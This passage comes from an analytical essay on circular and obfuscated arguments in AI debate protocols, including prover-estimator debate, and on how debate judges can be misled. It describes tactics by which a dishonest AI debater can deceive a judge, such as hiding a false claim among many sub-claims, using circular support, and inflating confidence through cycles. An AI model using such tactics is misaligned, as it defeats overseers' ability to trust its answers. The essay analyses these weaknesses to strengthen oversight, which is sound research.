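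Limiting debate to a polynomial number of rounds brings it back to PSPACE. Every problem in PSPACE is also in EXPTIME, and most computer scientists expect EXPTIME to be larger, though nobody has proved it. A limit on rounds therefore probably excludes some questions that unlimited debate could settle. This loss doesn't matter in practice, because nobody could run a debate of 2¹⁰⁰ rounds.

The rules could forbid repetition instead of limiting the rounds. This also ends every game with finitely many positions, but it can make the winner much harder to work out. Bläser and Czerner (2026), in *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History*, recount that chess generalized to boards of any size, with no limit on its length, is complete for exponential time. J. M. Robson proved in 1984 that a ban on repeated positions makes chess and checkers complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems that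 a computer can solve with exponential memory. Under such a ban, the legal moves depend on which of exponentially many positions have already occurred. Bläser and Czerner prove that Go under Chinese rules is also EXPSPACE-complete when the problem includes a compressed record of the earlier moves.

A ban doesn't make every game that hard, and its effect on a particular game can be difficult to determine. *A Note on Computational Complexity of Kill-all Go* (2019) leaves open whether one variant of Go is complete for PSPACE, EXPTIME or EXPSPACE. According to *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026), the ban made one Go program more than 1,000 times slower even on a four-by-four board.

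In a debate, it also matters which player the ban restricts. Suppose the graph game forbade returning to any earlier position, and the proponent defended P with Q and then Q with P. The opponent's only move would be to question P again, which the rule forbids. The opponent would therefore lose, and the proponent of the forged diary would win. If the rule instead stopped the proponent from citing a claim already under discussion, the proponent would have no argument for Q and would lose.

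This second rule works like the ban in the game for grounded semantics, where only the opponent may repeat arguments. As in that game, and for the same reasons, the winner on a finite graph is the same as if endless play counted as a loss for the proponent, so analyzing the rule doesn't need exponential memory.

### Skipping ahead in a chain

The opponent can expose a long circle without reciting all of it by asking the proponent which checkable document the chain of letters ends with. No such document exists, so the proponent can only answer with another letter in the circle or a document that doesn't support any of the letters.

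The opponent can also ask about the letter halfway around. The two debaters might agree on these statements:

- L₁ is genuine if L₇ is.
- L₇ is genuine if L₁ is.

Both are correct, and together they show the judge the whole circle. If the proponent denies one, the opponent asks about the letter in the middle of that half. After at most three questions like this, they reach a single link, which the judge can check by reading two letters. A circle of a million letters would take about twenty questions. The worry about circles longer than the transcript therefore applies mainly to formats where debaters must move one link at a time.

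Skipping ahead also helps with Demski's endless argument that 2 + 2 = 5. If a dishonest debater claims that the argument ends after 10⁹⁰ steps, the opponent can ask for the claim at that step, which is 2 + (10⁹⁰ + 2) = 10⁹⁰ + 5. The judge can see this is false without reading the claims in between.

### When the argument branches

A chain has only one claim at each depth, so the opponent knows what to ask for. If every claim needs two premises, there are 1,024 claims ten steps down and more than a million twenty steps down. An opponent who knows which claim at the twentieth step is false can reach it in twenty choices, but one who chooses at random will reach it in about one in a million debates.

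This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Barnes and Christiano described in their December 2020 update. One of their examples uses RSA-2048, a very large number whose prime factors nobody has found. The honest debater proves that the number is composite, using a test that doesn't reveal its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X, choosing X so that both claims seem equally likely. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to find out which. The dishonest debater can also say that the honest proof must contain a mistake somewhere.

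They also give a general recipe. To defend a false claim F, choose a statement A that seems about 50% likely to be true, and argue for F from two premises:

A
A ⇒ F

Exactly one of the two premises is false. It is the second if A is true and the first if A is false. The debater can then defend A with a new statement B, using the premises B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A, and split the other premise the same way. This gives four claims, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 claims.

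Barnes and Christiano thought that a judge might learn to distrust the argument about RSA-2048, because it looks different from an honest proof. But as far as they could tell, for every physics question in their experiments, a debater could build obfuscated arguments that the judge couldn't distinguish from honest ones.

A circular argument causes a different problem from an obfuscated one. In the circle of letters, every link is valid and the debaters may know the entire graph. More computing power might expose an obfuscated argument, but the circle has no false step to find. A rule for endless play settles the debate about the letters, but it doesn't help with an obfuscated argument, because that argument ends.

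A debater could hide a circle in a large argument. Suppose one of an argument's million branches leads back to its starting point, and nobody knows which. The opponent would then have as much trouble finding the circle as finding a single false claim. Barnes and Christiano concluded that one can trust a large argument only if checking branches at random would probably reveal any flaw. That condition would also exclude an argument with a hidden circle like this.

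A commenter on their post proposed that both debaters write out their complete arguments before the debate. The reply was that this works only when the arguments are short enough to write down. It would also work for circles, because a program could then find them all in linear time if it could recognize when two sentences make the same claim.

### The same claim in different words

Kovařík and Carey note that a designer can automatically block exact repetition of a string, but must rely on the judge to stop debaters from rephrasing earlier points. The judge may miss a disguised repetition or penalize a sound cyclic proof for returning to its own claim with a smaller number.

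*Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (Lai, 2026) measured how often language models return to earlier arguments in new words. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 debated 71 motions in six languages, with eight turns per debate. Another model extracted the arguments from each turn, and a program compared each argument with all the earlier ones using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.

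Lai then compared these scores with human judgments of 200 pairs of arguments in English and Chinese. Human annotators labelled each pair as new, related, partly repeated or substantially repeated, and agreed on 83% of the labels. The automatic scores matched the human ones much less well, partly because a rebuttal often repeats the claim it attacks. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation, embeddings scored 0.195, a model that processes both arguments together scored 0.255, and a language model acting as a judge scored 0.553. Automatically penalizing similar statements in a debate would therefore sometimes punish a debater for answering the opponent.

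Asking the models to add something new in every turn lowered the similarity scores slightly. But a less repetitive debate isn't necessarily less circular, because a debater could add new examples to an argument that still assumes its own conclusion.

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied a related fault, in which a model gets stuck in a loop while reasoning alone. They wrote 700 problems likely to cause loops, including long divisions and logical paradoxes. One small reasoning model looped on 62% of them, while Claude Opus 4.1 with extended reasoning looped on fewer than 5%. A model they examined closely returned to the same few ideas before it began repeating itself word for word. Using the internal states of two models, simple classifiers distinguished loops from normal reasoning with about 99% accuracy. A developer could look for these signals in a debater,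 but a judge who sees only the transcript could not. A debater could also defend the diary with a circular argument without getting stuck in a loop.

### How models respond to circular arguments

A language model acting as the judge also has to resist a circular argument once it sees one. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested this with factual questions in *Truth or Sophistry?*. They kept only the cases in which the model knew the answer and didn't accept a false one merely because somebody stated it. They then showed the model up to three arguments for the false answer, all containing the same fallacy. When the fallacy was circular reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B avoided the false answer 58% of the time on one set of questions, GPT-4 77% and DeepSeek-V3 97%.

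Some other arguments were much more persuasive than circular ones. The largest Llama model resisted circular arguments 89% of the time, but arguments that exploited an ambiguous word only 19% of the time. These are older models, and newer ones may do better. But resisting was easier in the test than it would be in AI debate, where the judge usually doesn't know the answer beforehand.

Models can also reject circles too readily. Bae (2026), in *Phantom Paradoxes*, gives this example: A says that B is true, B says that C is false, and C says that A is false and B is true. None of the three has a known value to start from, but only one of the eight possible combinations is consistent, with A and B true and C false. Bae gave four open models circular problems with exactly one solution, along with versions in which constants replaced the references that closed the circle. The models called the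 circular problems inconsistent 31 percentage points more often, although both versions had the same solution. A judge with this tendency might reject the sound circular argument about the lift as well as the unsound one about the diary.

Models also write circular arguments. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) lists circular reasoning among the recurring faults in incorrect olympiad solutions by models such as o1 and DeepSeek R1. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) includes it in a classification of errors in model-written proofs, and counts a proof as circular even if its premises contain the conclusion only in an equivalent form.

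Nobody appears to have published a count of support cycles in debates between language models before a judge. In the software negotiations that Cheng and colleagues ran, about 20% to 30% of the arguments lay in attack cycles once the system allowed attacks between pairs of agents. The system then accepted an average of 9.6 of about 22 arguments under the grounded semantics and 13.4 under the preferred semantics. A language model identified the attacks between pairs, and the system kept only those above a chosen confidence threshold, so the share of arguments in cycles depends partly on that threshold.

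## Probabilities and graded strengths on circular graphs

Christiano expected the judge of a debate to assign degrees of confidence to claims, not simply accept or reject them. Even if the letter and the diary in a circle each make the other only somewhat more credible, a judge who combines the numbers carelessly can still turn a little evidence into a lot of confidence.

### Two claims that raise each other

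Let x be the judge's confidence in the diary and y the judge's confidence in the letter. Evidence from elsewhere contributes a to the diary and b to the letter. Each document also lends the other a fraction w of its own credibility:

x = a + wy
y = b + wx

Substituting the second equation into the first gives x = (a + wb)/(1 − w²), as long as w isn't 1 or −1. When a = b, this simplifies to a/(1 − w).

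If w = 0.5 and a = b = 0.2, both documents end up at 0.4, twice their outside evidence. If w = 0.9 and a = b = 0.05, both end up at 0.5, ten times their outside evidence. The second pair has a quarter as much outside evidence as the first, but the judge trusts it more. If w = 1 and a = b = 0, the equations reduce to x = y, so any two equal values fit. If w = 1 and the documents have a little outside evidence, there is no solution, because each document would have to be more credible than the other.

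The extra confidence comes from double counting. Suppose the judge starts with 0.05 for each document and keeps updating. The first update raises the diary to 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.095, which is reasonable if the evidence for the letter also bears on the diary. But the letter has risen to 0.095 too, partly because of the diary, and the next update adds some of that increase back to the diary. Written out in full, the diary's final value is

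x = a + wb + w²a + w³b + …

The first two terms contain all the evidence. In the example they add up to 0.095, so the remaining 0.405 comes from counting the same evidence again around the cycle.

A judge could avoid this by passing from the letter to the diary only the credibility that the letter didn't get from the diary. Judea Pearl's belief propagation, a method from the 1980s for calculating probabilities on networks, uses this idea and is exact on networks without loops. In a longer loop, the evidence can still return through other claims. Among the twelve letters, evidence for L₁ comes back to L₁ after twelve steps, multiplied by w¹². With w = 0.9, this inflates the total by about 39%. In a circle of two documents, the evidence returns after two steps, and the total grows more than fivefold.

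When w is close to 1, small changes to it have large effects. A debater who persuades the judge to use 0.95 instead of 0.9 raises both documents from 0.5 to 1 without presenting any new evidence about either.

The same equations involve no double counting if the numbers are conditional probabilities. Let a be the probability that the diary is genuine if the letter is forged, and a + w the probability that it is genuine if the letter is genuine. Then x = a + wy is the law of total probability. With a = b = 0.05 and w = 0.9, each document is 95% likely to be genuine if the other is, and 5% likely if the other isn't, so each must have a probability of 0.5. With w = 1, either both documents are genuine or both are forged, and probability theory allows the judge to give the pair any probability. So before using the equations, the judge needs to know whether a stands for separate evidence or for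 a conditional probability.

The two documents might also lend each other different fractions, w and v. The equations then have exactly one solution when wv isn't 1, but repeated updating reaches it from every starting point only when wv is between −1 and 1. For example, if w = v = 2 and a = b = 0.2, the only solution is x = y = −0.2, which makes no sense as a degree of confidence, and the updated values grow without limit. A larger graph has exactly one solution, and updating reaches it, if the fractions coming into each claim add up to less than 1, counting attacks as positive.

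### When updated strengths settle

Dung's semantics sort arguments into accepted, rejected and undecided. A related field, quantitative argumentation, instead gives each argument an initial strength and adjusts it for the strengths of its attackers and supporters. A program repeats the adjustment until the strengths stop changing. *Modular Semantics and Characteristics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation Graphs* (Mossakowski and Neuhaus, 2018) divides each adjustment rule into two parts. One part combines the strengths of the attackers and supporters into a single number, and the other uses that number to adjust the argument's initial strength.

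They prove that every well-behaved rule of this kind settles when the graph has no cycles. The program can start with the arguments that have no attackers or supporters and work forwards, so one pass is enough.

On graphs with cycles, the outcome depends on the rule for computing strengths. Mossakowski and Neuhaus's "direct aggregation" rule is a general form of the equations for the diary and the letter. It adds the strengths of an argument's supporters and subtracts those of its attackers. It then divides the total by a damping number δ and adds the argument's initial strength. Setting δ = 2 is the same as setting w = 0.5. Mossakowski and Neuhaus prove that the strengths converge if every argument has fewer than δ attackers and supporters in total. The limit is again a series in which the same initial strengths recur, with less weight each time.

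They also give a small graph on which another rule never settles. Two arguments have initial strengths of 3/4 and 1/4, and each supports the other and attacks itself. In the first round, the stronger argument's attack on itself outweighs the support it receives, so it falls to 1/2, while the weaker one rises to 1/2. Attack and support now cancel for both arguments, so both return to their initial strengths and the cycle repeats. Changing the rule helps only up to a point, because Mossakowski and Neuhaus prove that every rule that adds up attackers and supporters, and has a few properties they consider essential, fails to settle on some graph.

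*Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation (Technical Report)* (Potyka, 2018) derives these convergence results from a single principle. If changing all the strengths by some amount changes the updated strengths by at most λ times that amount, and λ is less than 1, then every update brings any two sets of strengths closer together. There is therefore exactly one fixed point, and repeated updating always leads to it.

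When λ is larger, there may still be a single fixed point that updating never reaches. Potyka uses a similar graph, with initial strengths of 0.9 and 0.1, and a common rule called DF-QuAD. The strengths 9/14 and 5/14 satisfy the rule, but a program that starts from 0.9 and 0.1 ends up switching each argument's strength between almost 0 and almost 1. If the program instead moves each strength only halfway to its new value, the strengths settle. Potyka makes the steps smaller and smaller until the strengths change continuously. Nobody had found a graph on which this continuous version fails to settle, but there was no general proof that it always settles.

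Potyka describes the drawback of the rules that are sure to settle as a loss of open-mindedness. A small λ limits how far any argument's strength can move from its initial value. In one of his examples, an argument starts at 0.9 and faces 100 attackers that also have strength 0.9. It falls only to 0.811 under the Euler-based rule, but to 0.001 under a more open-minded rule. Mossakowski and Neuhaus offer the first rules that settle on every graph. One of these rules uses only the strongest attacker and the strongest supporter, and Potyka calculates that it can't change any strength by more than 0.25. A judge who followed it would have to keep at least 0.65 confidence in a claim that started at 0.9, however good the refutation was.

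Strengths can also settle on a value that makes no sense, so a proof that they converge does not prevent double counting. Under DF-QuAD, an argument with initial strength a and one supporter of strength y moves to a + (1 − a)y. Suppose the diary and the letter each start at 0.05 and support each other. Potyka's condition holds with λ = 0.95, so the strengths converge to a unique fixed point, which is 1 for both documents because 0.05 + 0.95 × 1 = 1. Each has a strength of about 0.43 after ten rounds and about 0.99 after a hundred. Any positive initial strength leads to the same fixed point.

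Ganguly, Mendez and Kampik (2026), in *Safety, Oscillation, Liveness, and Fairness in Quantitative Argumentation Dialogues*, still consider only graphs without cycles, which they describe as a common assumption. They study whether an argument's strength stays above a credibility threshold as people add further arguments. If the updates never settle, the argument has no final strength to compare with the threshold. Even without cycles, its strength may cross the threshold several times. In their main example, one argument's strength drops below 0.1 after an argument is added and rises above 0.1 again after the next addition.

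### Prover-estimator debate

AI debate can also use probabilities. In prover-estimator debate, one debater breaks claims into sub-claims and the other estimates how likely they are to be true. The method deals with obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can find the false sub-claim. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* calls the prover Alice and the estimator Bob, and its protocol goes as follows:

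1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with Bob's probability produces a yes or a no, and Alice gets a reward if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a small number of sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability to every combination of true and false sub-claims.
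4. A random draw from those probabilities picks one combination, and a rule agreed in advance determines what it implies about the main claim. If Alice said that Bob's earlier estimate was too low, she gains the implied answer (1 or 0) minus that estimate. If she said it was too high, she gains the reverse. Either amount can be negative.
5. Alice picks one sub-claim, Bob's probability for it becomes the new estimate in dispute, and the debate returns to step 2.
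6. After a fixed number of levels, d, the judge answers the last sub-claim, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's estimate was from the judge's answer.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Suppose the claim is that at least two of three port registers list the merchant, and in fact all three do. Bob puts the probability at 30%, and Alice says this is too low. If Bob then gives each register a 90% chance of listing the merchant, independently of the others, the chance that at least two do is 97.2%. On average this contradicts his first estimate by 0.672, and Alice gains in proportion. Bob could stay roughly consistent by giving each register 35%, which implies about 28% for the main claim. But then Alice picks a register, the judge finds the merchant's name in it, and Bob's estimate for that register is off by 0.65.

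Bob might try to hide one large error by spreading it over many sub-claims. If a claim needs 100 true sub-claims, he can say that exactly one of them is false without saying which. He is then completely wrong about the main claim but only one percentage point off on each sub-claim. The stability condition limits this. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the main answer is wrong with probability at most ρε. For the three registers ρ is 1.5, and for the 100 sub-claims it is 100. An error can therefore shrink by at most a factor of ρ from one level to the next. The payments grow by the same factor at each level, so Bob gains nothing by pushing an error further down.

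The completeness proof uses this to show that an honest Alice can secure an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any Bob, if she can answer every sub-claim she raises and her decomposition is stable. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability using conditional probabilities.

The soundness proof doesn't need stability. Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob says the main claim is false and gives each sub-claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, where Bob is off by only 0.1. If she hides the error among ten further sub-claims, he will be off by about 0.01. In general, for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has estimates that she can't, on average, distinguish from the truth. The proof constructs these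 estimates by correcting them wherever Alice could exploit them. The computation Bob needs grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims per level, so that number has to stay small.

The equilibrium result assumes that Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then chooses his best reply (a Stackelberg equilibrium). If the conditions on Alice's decompositions hold often enough, she answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly in every approximate equilibrium of this kind. For ε = 1%, this means more than 95% of questions. With ρ = 1.5 and d = 5, that guarantee requires each condition to fail on no more than about one question in 1,100.

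### Sampling sub-claims by their importance

Li keeps the stability condition but doesn't ask Bob to estimate probabilities. Alice answers the question, lists sub-claims and says which are true. Her answers to the sub-claims have to imply her answer to the main claim. Bob then either shows that her argument depends too heavily on individual sub-claims, in which case she loses, or picks a sub-claim at random for the next level. After d levels, Alice wins if the judge agrees with her answer to the last sub-claim.

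Fractional block sensitivity measures how fragile Alice's argument is. A set of sub-claims is decisive if reversing her answers to all of them would reverse the main answer. Bob gives each sub-claim a nonnegative weight so that every decisive set has a total weight of at least 1 and the sum of all the weights is as small as possible. That sum is the fractional block sensitivity. It equals the smallest ρ for which the argument is stable, and a computer can find it by linear programming.

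Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. Overturning her conclusion would take at least 17 errors among the 66. Bob can give each of these papers a weight of 1/17, for a total of about 3.9. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error would overturn her conclusion, so each of the 50 needs a weight of 1. With a limit of ρ = 4, the first argument passes and the second loses immediately.

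Bob picks sub-claims with probabilities proportional to their weights. If Alice's main answer is wrong, the sub-claims she answered wrongly form a decisive set, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ, even if he doesn't know which they are. The same reasoning applies at each level, so a wrong answer loses a single debate with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

Catching a wrong answer reliably therefore takes about ρᵈ debates. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, one debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching it, and about 4,700 debates are enough for a 99% chance. If every claim has 99 sub-claims, the full tree has about 9.5 billion leaves. Honesty is a dominant strategy for both players because an honest Alice with a suitable decomposition wins every debate whatever Bob does, and Bob's sampling works whatever Alice does.

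Li also proves that no protocol can do much better if its only information about human judgment comes from asking questions. If every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, any reliable protocol of this kind needs a number of questions proportional to ρᵈ. The proof assumes that the questions at the leaves are all different. If they were all about the same ledger page, the judge could settle them by reading it once.

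### A circle in either protocol

Neither paper mentions that a sub-claim might repeat a claim above it, and neither protocol checks for this. Both assume a tree with d levels whose leaves the judge can answer. In prover-estimator debate, the judge's answers at the bottom determine the correct answers on the next level up, and so on to the top. The completeness proof relies on the judge's last answer, and the soundness proof adds up a small possible gain for Alice over a finite number of rounds. Li's soundness proof follows an error down one level at a time until the judge sees it. The conclusions about circles below are therefore inferences from these proofs, not results in the papers.

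Repetition does no harm if the debate still reaches the judge. Suppose again that A and R may each support the other. Alice could defend R with A, A with R, and R with A again before citing the ledger. She would waste two levels, but both protocols would still work if d were large enough.

The diary and the letter have no such way out, because they lack a last level that the judge can answer. They still pass the stability test, since P has one premise and ρ is therefore 1, the lowest possible value for an argument whose conclusion depends on its premises at all.

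When w = 1 and a = b = 0, any equal values fit, so in prover-estimator debate Bob can give P and Q the same probability at every level, and the reward terms for inconsistency average zero. Only the judge's last answer favors one value over another. Suppose the judge has to guess, and calls 75% of such documents genuine in a pattern neither debater can predict. Bob does best to estimate 75%, and Alice does best to answer "genuine" whether or not the diary is genuine. The soundness theorem then limits Alice's reward by how often she agrees with the judge's guess rather than how often she is right.

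Developers might notice the problem from the payoffs. With ρ = 1, Alice would average 0.75 on these questions, compared with 1 on questions she can answer correctly and prove. But if the debaters learned to predict the judge's guesses, she could earn the full reward on circular questions too.

Li's soundness result is more robust. The proof assumes that Alice's main answer is right whenever her sub-answers are, and that the judge never confirms a wrong answer. It doesn't assume that the judge can confirm the right one. Suppose both documents are forged and Alice says the diary is genuine. At each level, Bob can only choose the other document, and after d levels Alice is still calling a forgery genuine. She loses if the judge rejects every answer they can't confirm, but a judge who accepts plausible answers would let her win.

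The completeness result doesn't hold for these documents. If both are genuine, an honest Alice also ends at a claim the judge can't confirm, so she loses, just as she would if endless play counted against the proponent. She loses too if she calls them forgeries without independent evidence, so training gives her no reason to prefer the true answer.

An honest Alice can still win with a grounded claim if its support fits into d levels and is stable enough, but she has to keep the circle out of her argument. If she lists both A and P as reasons for R, Bob may randomly choose P, and she could lose the debate even though the claim is true and she could have proved it.

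The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, publishes open problems for researchers to work on. Its *Computational Complexity Theory* gives ten problems about debate protocols, such as bringing counterarguments back into prover-estimator debate and stopping debaters from exploiting systematic human errors. It doesn't mention circular arguments.

The closest item is a separate problem, the independence of evidence. AISI warns that an AI system could make people overconfident by offering many pieces of evidence that look independent but come from the same source. Bob can allow for this within one level, because he estimates the sub-claims jointly. If two witnesses heard the story from the same sailor, he can treat their reports as both true or both false. But his estimates cover only one level at a time, so they don't show that the evidence for a letter three levels down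 is the diary at the top.

Calculating probabilities for the whole graph at once would avoid this, but AISI points out that even basic Bayesian inference can take exponential time in general. AISI also asks whether oversight methods such as debate could themselves settle questions about independence. For the diary and the letter, the debaters could argue about who owned each document and when, and this might end at sales records and archive catalogues that the judge can read.
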